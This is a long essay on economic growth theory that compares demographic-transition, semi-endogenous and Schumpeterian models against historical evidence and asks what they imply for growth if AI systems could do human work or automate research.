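Birth rates had been falling in Europe for more than a century when Galor, Weil and Jones built their models. Kremer had already produced the same pattern in 1993 by assuming that population growth rises with income when people are poor and falls with income when they are rich. Galor and Weil improve on this by giving a reason for the fall, but they too chose their assumptions to produce it. The theory is more credible if the fall depends on the conditions it specifies, which differ between the two models. In Jones's model births fall when people are rich enough, and in Galor and Weil's they fall when technology changes fast enough.

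If rising income triggers the fall in births, births should start to fall at a similar income in every country. If the pace of technology matters, they should start to fall at about the same time in countries that share new technology, even when their incomes differ. The birth rate peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, although Germany was considerably poorer. That favours Galor and Weil. France is hard to explain with either model, because births there began to fall around the end of the eighteenth century, long before they fell in England, where incomes were higher and industry was more advanced.

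Jones's birth rule can also be tested against data from after he fitted it. In 2019, world output was about $9,700 per person in 1990 dollars. At that income his rule gives population growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, but the actual rate was close to 1 per cent. His simulated population growth also peaks in 2025, more than half a century after the actual peak. World averages hide large differences between countries, but both errors suggest that something besides income has been lowering birth rates.

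The link between technology and schooling has some direct support. Galor and Weil cite a 1996 study by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, who found that new crop varieties in India during the green revolution raised the return to schooling and that enrolment rose in response. The study tests only this step of the argument, and doesn't show that the same step caused births to fall in Victorian England.

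Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, compares the triggers that economists have proposed for the demographic transition and examines the evidence for each. He helped create the theory, so his assessment is not independent. Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries in 1500 CE supports the Malthusian part of the theory but does not test what ended that regime.

Galor and Weil say their model does not fully apply to today's developing countries. These countries can import technology, so their own population size hardly affects how fast their technology improves. They can also import medicine, and some have had much faster population growth than Europe ever did while poorer than Europe was in the nineteenth century. The theory therefore applies mainly to Europe and its offshoots, which went through the transition only once, although the timing varied somewhat between countries.

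Even the role of population is uncertain. Galor and Weil point out that the return to schooling might depend on how advanced technology is rather than how fast it changes. That would give many of the same results without needing feedback from population to ideas, since growth would take off eventually even if population never changed. They prefer their own assumption because the alternative implies that new technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas some inventions of the industrial revolution favoured unskilled ones.

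### Was there a stagnation to escape from?

Ron Nielsen, whose hyperbolic fits to world population came up earlier, argues that there was never a separate age of stagnation. A hyperbola is almost flat for a long time and then very steep, so a single process can look like a long stagnation followed by a take-off. If he is right, it is a mistake to explain the take-off separately.

This objection is strong for population but weaker for income. In Galor and Weil's own model, population growth speeds up gradually throughout the Malthusian regime, so they would expect a smooth curve in the population figures. Income per person stagnates in their theory, and the best evidence for that is from England, where real wages were about the same in 1630 as in 1300. Roodman found that a smooth accelerating curve describes world income per person badly.

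The evidence is much weaker for the world as a whole. The early world series show stagnant income partly because their compilers assumed it, so the series cannot confirm a theory that makes the same assumption.

Davidson thinks theories like these explain the long run well, and he puts more weight on them than on the idea that growth simply jumped. He also warns against trusting them too much, because they are fairly complex and economists designed them to reproduce the patterns they explain.

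### Workers who are not born

Neither model includes machines. Galor and Weil explain that capital has no role in their mechanism and that adding it would not change their qualitative results. That is reasonable for machines that help people work, since an economy with more of these machines still needs people to operate them.

In both models, growth stops accelerating because parents choose to have fewer children, an explanation that does not apply to machines that replace people. Every worker and researcher in these models is somebody's child, and raising a child takes parents' time, which technology never reduces. In Jones's model, an hour spent on children produces the same number of births today as in 25,000 BCE, while an hour of work produces far more goods, so children become relatively more expensive as people get richer. Neither model has an equation for workers that people could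 build out of output, as they might if AI systems could do a person's whole job. Parents' choice to have fewer children would not limit the number of such workers.

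## What does steady growth since the late nineteenth century say about the right model?

Once birth rates fell in the richer countries, extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth there stopped accelerating. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even though population growth fell from a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1870s to about half a per cent in the late 2010s. Research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has stayed level or declined. Davidson notes that the steady trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole than in the United States.

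These facts rule out the simplest fully endogenous model. With β at zero and λ at 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a twentyfold rise in research should have raised productivity growth from about 1 per cent a year to about 20 per cent. Charles Jones pointed out this mismatch in 1995. Since then, most growth theorists have assumed either that ideas get harder to find or that researchers spread across more and more products.

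### Jones's accounting

In semi-endogenous models, where ideas get harder to find, technology grows in the long run at r times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Only a growing population can keep that number rising forever, but it can rise faster than population for many decades while the share of people doing research rises.

Jones used this model to divide American growth since the 1950s into its sources, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

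| Source | Contribution to growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 points a year |
| More schooling | 0.5 points |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 points |
| Population growth | 0.3 points |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 points |
| Total | 2.0 points |

Machines and buildings are missing from the table because their value grew only as fast as output. Schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade over the twentieth century, and each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 per cent. The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 per cent, mostly because more women took jobs. The figure for talent comes from a study of how falling discrimination let more women and Black Americans into work that suited them.

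Population growth therefore explains only about a sixth of the total, which Jones rounds to 20 per cent. The other gains are one-off. Giving everyone two more years of school, for example, permanently raises a country's income but not its growth rate.

The split between population and research depends on the value assumed for r. Jones attributes one point of growth to new ideas, but he has no reliable figure for r or the growth of research effort. Official statistics miss much of the work of starting new firms, and most of the research they record is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. He assumes r is a third, which implies that the share of workers doing research grew by 2 per cent a year. If r were a half, that share would have grown by 1 per cent a year, and population growth would explain a quarter of total growth. If r were 1, the research share would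 not have grown at all, and population growth would explain half.

The accounting also shows a weakness in the semi-endogenous explanation. With r at a third, the fall in American population growth since the 1870s should by itself have cut long-run income growth by about half a percentage point. Growth stayed near 2 per cent because one-off gains made up the difference, and the theory does not explain why those gains were the right size.

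### The predicted slowdown

Years of schooling and the share of workers in research cannot rise forever, so the growth that comes from raising them must eventually end. Americans born in the 1970s already had about 14 years of schooling, and those born later seem to be getting slightly less. Once these one-off gains end, only the contribution from population growth remains in Jones's figures, at 0.3 per cent a year.

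If the research share stopped rising, growth would slow gradually. With β at about 3, as aggregate American data suggest, Jones's formula implies that growth from new ideas would take about 29 years to fall halfway from 1 per cent a year to a third of a per cent. Growth in research employment has already slowed in the United States, from 3.4 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 per cent between 2003 and 2018. It slowed by a similar amount in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones does not know how much of China's research adds to the world's knowledge and how much catches up with it.

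If the number of researchers begins to shrink, the model predicts a ceiling on technology. Suppose technology grows by 1 per cent a year today, β is 3, λ is 1, and the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year from now on. Technology then approaches a ceiling of 1.59 times today's level. Even the simplest fully endogenous model predicts a ceiling in this case, at 2.7 times today's level.

The slowdown could also be a long way off. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work in research. Jones calculates that if economic development in China, India and elsewhere multiplied that number by three to seven, incomes would eventually be 44 to 91 per cent higher, which could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors in 2016. He cites an estimate that removing the barriers that keep women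 out would add up to 0.3 points a year over the same period.

Growth might not slow smoothly, either. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study a semi-endogenous model in which old knowledge goes out of date. If each advance makes the next one much harder to find, new ideas can fail to replace obsolete ones. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discoveries become easier again, and the economy alternates between periods of high and low innovation. They describe the parameter values that produce these cycles as a theoretical stress test, so the result shows only that such cycles are possible.

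### Steady growth from steady effort

Schumpeterian models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are fully endogenous models in which research spreads over more products as the economy grows. Alwyn Young proposed an early version in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, arguing that when innovation becomes more profitable, people may simply develop more varied solutions to similar problems. In the usual form,

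growth rate of technology = δ · (X/Q)^λ,

where X is research effort, Q is the number of product lines and δ is a constant. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products. Each product still has ten researchers, so each improves as fast as before.

These models explain why economies with larger populations do not grow faster. They also predict that growth can stay steady with a constant share of people in research, even if the number of researchers does not rise. If population fell and products disappeared at the same rate, these models predict that the remaining products would keep improving, while semi-endogenous models predict a ceiling.

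But research has grown much faster than population. Between 1981 and 2003, American research employment grew by 3.4 per cent a year and population by about 1 per cent, so the number of researchers per person rose by about two-thirds. If the number of products had grown in line with population, growth should have sped up. Instead, growth slowed after about 2003. A defender of these models has to argue that products multiplied faster than people, that extra researchers on the same product add very little, or that official figures exaggerate the rise in research.

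Most Schumpeterian models still need β to be exactly zero for each product, which is the same knife-edge condition as before. *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) avoids this condition. In its model, output rises more than in proportion to the knowledge that firms build up, which would normally make growth accelerate. But faster progress also raises profits, which attracts new firms. Each firm then has a smaller share of the market and less reason to spend on research. Firms keep entering until the return on each firm's research is constant, and growth settles at a steady rate. This happens over a wide range of parameter values, and the economy returns to the steady rate after a disturbance.

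Davidson finds two of the model's implications implausible. First, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, but many industries have become more concentrated. Second, if a government banned new firms, output would become infinite in finite time, so founding companies would be an enormous economic mistake. The model only slightly raised his confidence that long-run growth will be steady, though he accepts that some other balancing force may exist.

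Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extended the model to allow constant or decreasing, as well as increasing, returns to firms' knowledge. In the extended model, how fast an economy moves back to steady growth depends on how far away it is, and the pattern shows which kind of returns it has. Using data on many countries since the industrial revolution, they found increasing returns. That supports Peretto's assumption if his model is right, but it does not test the model against a semi-endogenous one.

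The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that the problem affects almost all Schumpeterian models. These models assume that large enough quantities of old products can make up for a lack of new ones, and that a fixed number of researchers per product keeps each product improving at a steady rate. If people kept cutting the number of products and moved the researchers to those that remained, those products would improve faster and faster, and in most of the models output could become infinite almost at once. No real economy could move people that quickly, but any country, firm or foundation could have tried a milder version, and the models imply that the gains would have been huge. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper, estimates that permanently cutting product variety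 to its early modern level would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in income.

Young's model avoids this result by assuming that extra researchers on the same product soon add almost nothing. According to the working paper, that assumption is empirically questionable. It also comes close to assuming what the theory is supposed to explain, since a larger population then cannot speed up progress on any product, even if the number of products stays the same.

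### What the tests found

Bloom and his colleagues, whose 2020 study gave the modern estimate of r, tested whether β is zero. They compared growth in productivity with research effort for the whole American economy and for particular technologies. Jones summarises the results. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for some four decades, while research effort on chips rose 18-fold. Had β been zero and λ 1, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold. Since it stayed the same, the difficulty of finding ideas must have risen 18-fold, and with λ at 1

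β = ln 18 / (0.35 × 40) = 2.9/14 ≈ 0.2.

They found a positive β almost everywhere, including in crop yields, in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual firms. β was about 3 for the economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

Bloom and his colleagues studied separate products so that they could also test Schumpeterian models, which assume constant returns at the level of the product. Trammell does not think their test settles the matter. He cites a 2025 argument by Philippe Aghion and his colleagues that entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes hard to improve and replace it with a new one that has more room for progress. Ideas could then get harder to find for every existing product while the economy as a whole kept growing steadily. Corn, soybeans and chips all have long research histories, so this argument would lead us to expect ideas for improving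 them to get harder to find.

Statistical tests on whole countries have given conflicting results. Jakob Madsen's *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* used indicators of innovation and product variety in OECD countries over the past century, and favoured the Schumpeterian models. Peter Kruse-Andersen's 2017 test on American data from 1953 to 2014 favoured the semi-endogenous ones.

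Herzer (2022), in *Semi-endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, reviewed the earlier comparisons and found much support for Schumpeterian models, but also flaws in every study. Many used patents to measure knowledge, which are a poor guide to how much people know. Some compared series that both rise over time, and such series can look related even when they aren't.

A third flaw directly affects the choice between the theories. If growth is steady, a Schumpeterian model needs research intensity (research effort relative to the size of the economy) to stay near a fixed level, while a semi-endogenous model allows it to drift upwards for decades. Statisticians test for drift by checking whether a series returns to its average after a disturbance, and a test that includes too few past values can mistake a drifting series for a stable one.

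For his own test, Herzer measured knowledge by productivity, research by the number of researchers and the size of the economy by employment. His method, explained in a 2020 working version of the paper, looks for combinations of these series that stay in a stable relationship even though each one drifts. He applied it to the United States and separately to 19 other OECD countries, using data for 1980 to 2014, and found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth.

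Thirty-five years is a short period for estimating a long-run relationship. National data are also a poor test of the theory because, as Jones points out, Luxembourg's growth does not depend only on ideas invented there.

Davidson gives about a 75 per cent chance that growth in human population ultimately explains the recent period of steady growth. Trammell's best guess is that ideas becoming harder to find accounts for most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher. Both views seem reasonable. The product studies count strongly against constant returns for long-established products, and the Schumpeterian alternatives need an explanation for why people never tried to collect such large gains. But the evidence doesn't rule out that research has spread over new products to some extent.

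### Why the ancient record hardly helps

All these tests need separate figures for technology and research effort. Nobody counted researchers before the twentieth century, so modellers have to infer both from population for earlier periods. As a result, the long record does not determine β.

The ancient record does count against one extreme case, in which the number of products always grew in line with population and a constant share of people always did research. Technology would then have improved at the same rate in a world of four million people as in a world of a billion, and population growth would not have accelerated. Acceleration before 1800, and Kremer's finding that larger isolated regions advanced further, suggest that research was not always spread so thinly across products. But Schumpeterian theorists built their models for firms that profit from patents and new products, not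 for ancient farmers.

### Could the steady century be a pause?

Anyone who trusts Roodman's accelerating curve can treat the steady growth since the late nineteenth century as a temporary departure from it. Davidson considers this possible, but he also suggests that the period could be a transition from accelerating to slowing growth. He is more inclined to think the steady period is temporary because theorists have found it hard to explain why growth should stay exponential without a knife-edge condition. He thinks 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise in the growth rate.

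Steady growth since the late nineteenth century rules out a large B but not a small one. American income per person rose almost 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. With Roodman's B of 0.55 for world output, that rise would have made growth nearly five times as fast, which did not happen. With a B of 0.1, the growth rate would have risen by only a third, say from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent a year. The Depression, two world wars and changes in how statisticians measure output could hide a rise that small. With so small a B, the explosion would still be more than 400 years away.

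The pause in acceleration has been short in years, but the economy has grown a great deal during it. American income per person has doubled four times since 1870, whereas world income per person did not double between 10,000 BCE and 1820. The near-standstill of the first millennium also ended, but world output did not double during it. In an accelerating model, growth depends on the size of the economy, not the date, so four doublings at a constant rate are strong evidence that the old feedback loop no longer operates. They are only weak evidence about what would happen if the loop restarted, because throughout that period richer people had fewer children, not more.

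## Does the choice of model matter if AI can do the work of people?

If AI systems could do everything that people do at work, firms could use part of their output to build more of them, and labour would again grow with output, as it did before birth rates fell. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that nearly every standard growth model then predicts much faster growth, including models that disagree about the past. On this view, a forecaster who expects such AI hardly needs to know which model explains history. This conclusion largely holds for whether growth would speed up, but it holds less well for how much and for how long, and it fails if AI can do research but not most other work.

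### When growth accelerates

Erdil and Besiroglu start with the production function

Y = A · K^d,

where K now stands for everything people can build with output, including AI workers, and d is its exponent. Technology follows the semi-endogenous research equation, and a fixed share of output pays for research. Suppose that output doubles and stays there. Investors can afford twice as many machines and AI workers, which raises output by a factor of 2^d. Research effort also doubles, which eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^r. The combined effect is 2^(r+d). If r + d is greater than 1, this is more than the doubling that started the process, and growth accelerates.

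With the modern estimate of 0.32 for r, the condition holds if d is above 0.68. If land is the only input that people cannot build, d equals 1 minus the land share. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 per cent, which makes d about 0.95.

Malthusian populations also had to meet this condition for growth to accelerate, with r greater than the land share. A farming economy with a land share of a third narrowly fails it, while an automated modern economy meets it easily. Historians can therefore disagree about whether the ancient feedback loop was strong enough to accelerate growth and still agree about an automated economy.

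The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that such models require d to be exactly 1. That is true of a model without research, but when research responds to output, any d above 0.68 gives acceleration.

Its doubt about r is more serious. It predicts that r will fall towards zero as automated researchers multiply, and compares them to guest workers in Qatar, who are so numerous that each adds very little. The comparison is poor because the Qatar example concerns production, where buildings and machines may not keep up with the number of workers. But r could still fall, because economists estimated it from a twentyfold rise in research effort, and automation might bring a far larger rise. If d is 0.95, the acceleration would stop only if r fell below 0.05, about a sixth of its current estimate.

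Meeting the condition does not make growth fast. Once the model has settled into acceleration, with λ at 1, its scale exponent is

B = (r + d − 1) / (1/β + d),

or about 0.21 if β is 3.1 and d is 0.95. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by only 16 per cent. An economy on this path that started at 3 per cent a year would take 140 years to reach 30 per cent, and its output would rise about 47,000-fold on the way, roughly as much as world output has risen since 10,000 BCE. For explosive growth within a few decades, the growth rate has to jump when AI workers arrive. The size of the jump depends on how cheaply firms can build them.

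### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu's other calculation leaves out technical progress. It uses an exogenous model,

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3,

in which A never changes and L counts human and AI workers together. An AI worker that does as much as a person costs c dollars to build. Growth is fastest if investors put 70 per cent of their money into AI workers and 30 per cent into other capital. When the whole stock is worth W dollars, output is then

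0.54 · A · W / c^0.7.

Output per dollar of capital stays the same however large the stock becomes, because workers and machines grow together. Erdil and Besiroglu work out A from American figures for 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion of output. If people invest a share s of output, and the stock does not wear out,

growth rate = 1,262 · s / c^0.7.

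This is above 30 per cent a year if

c < 150,000 · s^(10/7).

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c, the capital needed to do one worker's work, at $15,000. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips buys about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year. At $15,000 a worker, each dollar of capital produces about $1.50 of output a year, so saving a fifth of output, as Western countries often have, is enough for 30 per cent growth.

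The $15,000 is the price of a year's computing, but the model should use the price of a worker that lasts. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the chip capacity for one worker costs about $19,000 and lasts three years. If other capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year, the saving rate has to be about 43 per cent, excluding the cost of electricity. They get 40 per cent when they keep their original price and allow for depreciation of 30 per cent a year. Some East Asian countries have saved that much.

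Computing has probably become cheaper since they wrote in 2023. They cite a trend of its price halving every two and a half years, which would bring the $15,000 down to about $6,500 by late 2026. This is a projection, and heavy demand for AI chips could keep actual prices higher. The table uses their formula without depreciation.

| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
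|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10^15 calculations a second, 2023 prices | $15,000 | 20% |
| The same, with prices on trend to late 2026 | $6,500 | 11% |
| Brain at 10^16 calculations a second, 2023 prices | $150,000 | 100% |
| The same, with prices on trend to late 2026 | $65,000 | 56% |
| Computing for $6,500 plus a $100,000 robot | $106,500 | 79% |

Depreciation of 30 per cent a year would double every saving rate in the table, leaving only the first two rows possible. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does matters more than three years of falling chip prices, since 10^16 is at the higher end of Carlsmith's range. For physical work, the cost of the robot matters even more. The $100,000 is roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, and cheaper chips hardly change the total. But a robot that works day and night could replace about four people on 40-hour weeks, which would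 cut the required saving rate from 79 to about 30 per cent.

If population doubles and technology stays the same, output doubles because there are twice as many people to consume it. If the extra workers are AIs, the existing population would have to consume all the extra output, and they may not want twice as much of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that there is some truth in this, but reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times without new technology. They don't strongly endorse this calculation, because it simplifies so much.

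Machines may not have to be cheap to replace workers in the long run. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do all work, even at a high cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. Cheaper computing would make this happen sooner.

### Constant, rising or infinite growth

Suppose AI workers become cheap enough for the economy to grow 30 per cent a year. The exogenous and semi-endogenous models can both fit the steady growth of the past century, but they predict different growth after that point. If machines can replace people throughout production and land is not a constraint, output is roughly A · K and the growth rate is roughly s · A. The growth rate is therefore constant if technology is constant, and rises as technology improves. The table ignores depreciation and starts each case at 30 per cent growth, compounded continuously.

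| Technology | Later growth | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | stays at 30% | 4.5-fold | 20-fold |
| Improves 1% a year from outside | 60% after 70 years | 4.7-fold | 23-fold |
| Improves through research, β = 3.1 | infinite after about 14 years | 6.5-fold | 220-fold |

The choice of model has little effect on a five-year forecast but a large effect on a ten-year one. Only the semi-endogenous model, in the last row, reaches infinity.

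The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that people would keep investing enough for growth to accelerate. It argues that output has value only if somebody wants it, and that each extra purchase brings less satisfaction. If capital owners spent all their income on more capital, it says, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. In Trammell and Korinek's model with improving technology, the return on saving rises as growth speeds up, and people keep investing enough for growth to accelerate unless they become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. That could happen, but preferences would have to change at incomes nobody has yet had.

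The think tank also follows the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that technology improves by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. In a model without a land limit, output could still grow by 30 per cent a year, because most of the growth comes from building more AI workers. A land limit would eventually slow that growth.

The models also leave out laws and institutions, which the think tank does not expect to survive such rapid change in their current form. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they don't treat the models as decisive. If AI can do most or all economic tasks, they think there is about a 50% chance of explosive growth this century.

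### If AI automates only research

The choice of model matters most if AI can do research but cannot replace people in the rest of the economy. In that case, d is only the share of machines and buildings, about a third, so the condition r + d > 1 requires r to be above two-thirds, twice the modern estimate.

Trammell and Korinek use a version in which technology multiplies labour only, so the threshold for r is 1. With r at a third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year. If population is constant, growth still fades to zero.

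There could be a boom before that. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the chip capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months. If research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold and stayed there, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, productivity that had been growing by 1 per cent a year would roughly triple in ten years. By then its growth would have fallen back to about 3 per cent a year. Such a boom might last long enough for researchers to develop machines that can also take over production, so the result for research alone might never apply for long.

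Fully endogenous models have different implications. Some explain steady growth by assuming that experiments must be run in sequence, so extra researchers, whether human or AI, barely speed up research. In Schumpeterian models, firms innovate only as fast as their expected profits justify. Many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research, so automating research changes nothing.

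r may also be higher for automated research than for the whole economy, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why. A larger AI system may be more useful than many separate ones, whereas people can't merge their brains. Laboratories could also run many copies of their best system, while human research has had to recruit people of lower average ability as it grew. One estimate of r that corrects for this decline is about 0.6. For computer chips alone, r is about 5, and for the efficiency of AI software it seems to be above 1.

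There are also reasons to expect lower returns. If researchers learn from what happens when people use new products, even a vast number of virtual researchers would have to wait for people to use them. Progress in one industry may also do little for others. In the Foundation for American Innovation's example, better ways of making pizza do not help make hamburgers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links between industries directly. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth keeps accelerating if the two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

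A simplified example shows why a little automation in a second sector can matter. Suppose the number of virtual researchers is proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency, and r is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips. If AI does only the software research, doubling the virtual researchers eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^0.8, which is less than a doubling, so progress fades. If AI also does 5 per cent of chip research, the same doubling multiplies chip research effort by 2^0.05 and chip efficiency by 2^0.25. The combined gain of 2^1.05 is just enough to keep progress accelerating.

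In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and nobody knows how quickly AI will automate the hardest tasks.

Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of that paper's four authors, had earlier done the mathematical work behind *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. The essay puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, and they come from much the same line of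 work as the 2026 model, so they do not confirm it independently.

Evidence from 2026 on the strength of the loop is still thin. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI companies report that AI has sped up their own research, but a loop too weak to sustain itself could also produce a speed-up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration more strictly, as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing. Its theoretical models show how shortages of people, computing or data could break the loop, and how higher output might pay for more computing and data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists the computing needed for experiments among the things that could slow software progress.

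Models that simply count virtual researchers may also exaggerate the loop, because they imply that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than a leading researcher such as Alec Radford. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. In principle, comparing both with the growth of research inputs would give a better measure of r for AI than the figure for the whole economy.

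### Tasks that stay human

People might keep some tasks because AI cannot do them, the law forbids AI from doing them, or customers prefer a person. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, religious services and the supervision of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of baristas, whose work machines can already do. Baristas in Washington earn about $17 an hour, against an average wage of $2 to $3 in India, because richer customers will pay for human service.

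The effect on output depends on how easily people can do without the human tasks. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 when abundance in one task cannot easily make up for scarcity in another. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people still do a fraction f of all tasks and AI does the rest in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1−σ)).

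With f at 10 per cent and σ at a half, output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from people moving out of the automated tasks, so each remaining task has ten times as many workers. The other factor of ten comes from the unlimited output of the automated tasks. With f at 25 per cent and σ at a third, which they consider pessimistic, output still rises 8-fold.

A one-off gain of this kind is compatible with almost any growth rate, depending on how long it takes. A 100-fold rise means growth of about 58 per cent a year over ten years, or under 10 per cent a year over fifty. The supply of AI work would also be limited. If AI raised the amount of work on each task only tenfold, output could not rise more than tenfold, even with every task automated.

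Gradual automation could also explain the steady growth of the past. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this model, if σ is one half and there is enough capital, automating 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year makes output per person grow by about 2 per cent a year, which matches American growth since 1870. In the same model, growth accelerates rapidly once machines can do every task, but steady growth beforehand does not show when or whether that will happen.

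### Land and energy

With a fixed supply of land, the choice between exogenous and semi-endogenous models matters again. If technology improves at an exogenous rate and everything except land can be accumulated, output growth settles at the rate of technical progress divided by the land share. With progress of 1 per cent a year and a land share of 5 per cent, output grows by 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent when production still needs a constant number of people. This is below the usual threshold for explosive growth, and the rate does not accelerate. In the semi-endogenous model, growth keeps accelerating because r, at 0.32, is far above the land share.

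The economy also has room to expand physically. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 per cent of habitable land, and that people use roughly a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. If output needed land in fixed proportion, it could rise more than 60-fold before buildings covered all habitable land, which would take about 16 years at 30 per cent annual growth. More efficient use of land would extend that period. These limits therefore do not rule out a short period of explosive growth, though they may rule out a long one.

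If an automated economy ran short of energy, the share of output going to natural resources could also rise again, reversing the kind of fall seen in England's land share. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. If machines multiplied faster than resource-saving technology improved, and nothing could easily replace land or energy, resource owners would receive a growing share of output. Once that share passed r, growth would stop accelerating. With r below 1, growth would later fade as well, even if machines did all the work, because it would depend on resource savings that became ever harder to find.

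## Which facts of history should shape a forecast of AI-driven growth?

No economy has run on machines that can do everything people do, so forecasters have to reason from economies where people did the work. Six facts about those economies matter for the forecast, some much more than others.

| Fact | How strongly it separates the models | What it implies for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rates have risen more than tenfold | Very strongly against a constant rate, but not between a smooth curve and jumps | Growth of 30% a year is not impossible just because nobody has seen it |
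| The rise came with scale | Moderately in favour of a link from people to ideas, weakly on its strength | More workers and researchers probably mean faster growth |
| The rise was uneven | Weakly in favour of jumps or long-lasting shocks | Dates taken from a fitted curve need wide margins |
| It stopped when extra output no longer produced extra people | Strongly against a curve that explodes whatever happens to births | Growth stays steady or slows until something else makes labour grow with output |
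| No leading economy has sustained growth far above the fastest growth of population | Weakly | Slow growth in the number of workers may have limited output growth, and AI workers could remove that limit |
| Catch-up economies have reached about 10% a year | Hardly at all | Large societies can adapt to 10%, but nobody has tried 30% |

### Growth outside the range anyone has seen

Many people doubt forecasts of 30 per cent growth because no country has come close to it. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have led people in 1750 to wrongly rule out 3 per cent growth, and people in 5000 BCE to wrongly rule out 0.3 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's figures range over five orders of magnitude, though more than half of that range comes from guesses about the time before farming.

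Davidson accepts that reaching 30 per cent growth by 2100 would require a tenfold rise in the growth rate, faster than any before it. How likely that seems depends, as with Hanson's jumps, on whether we count in years or in doublings of output. World growth has risen tenfold twice since 10,000 BCE. If another such rise is equally likely in any year, the chance of one by 2100 is roughly 1 per cent. If it is equally likely in any doubling of output, the chance is about one in three, since output will double three more times by 2100 if growth stays at 3 per cent.

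### Scale, slowdowns and the choice of centuries

In an exponentially growing economy, doubling output doubles the amount added each year. AI Impacts estimates that historically each doubling of output multiplied that amount by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, so the percentage growth rate rose by 41 to 68 per cent. That corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75, close to Roodman's estimates for output. The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because De Long and Roodman rely on many of the same population figures.

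Davidson used this pattern to build a forecast that starts from today's growth rate instead of the faster one on Roodman's curve. He calculated how much the growth rate had changed each time output rose by a fixed factor, then drew future changes at random from these past changes. On average, the growth rate had multiplied by about 1.4 with each doubling of output. Starting from 3.5 per cent in 2020, growth would pass 30 per cent after six or seven doublings, which would take about 60 years. His median date for reaching 30 per cent is 2082, compared with 2043 in Roodman's model.

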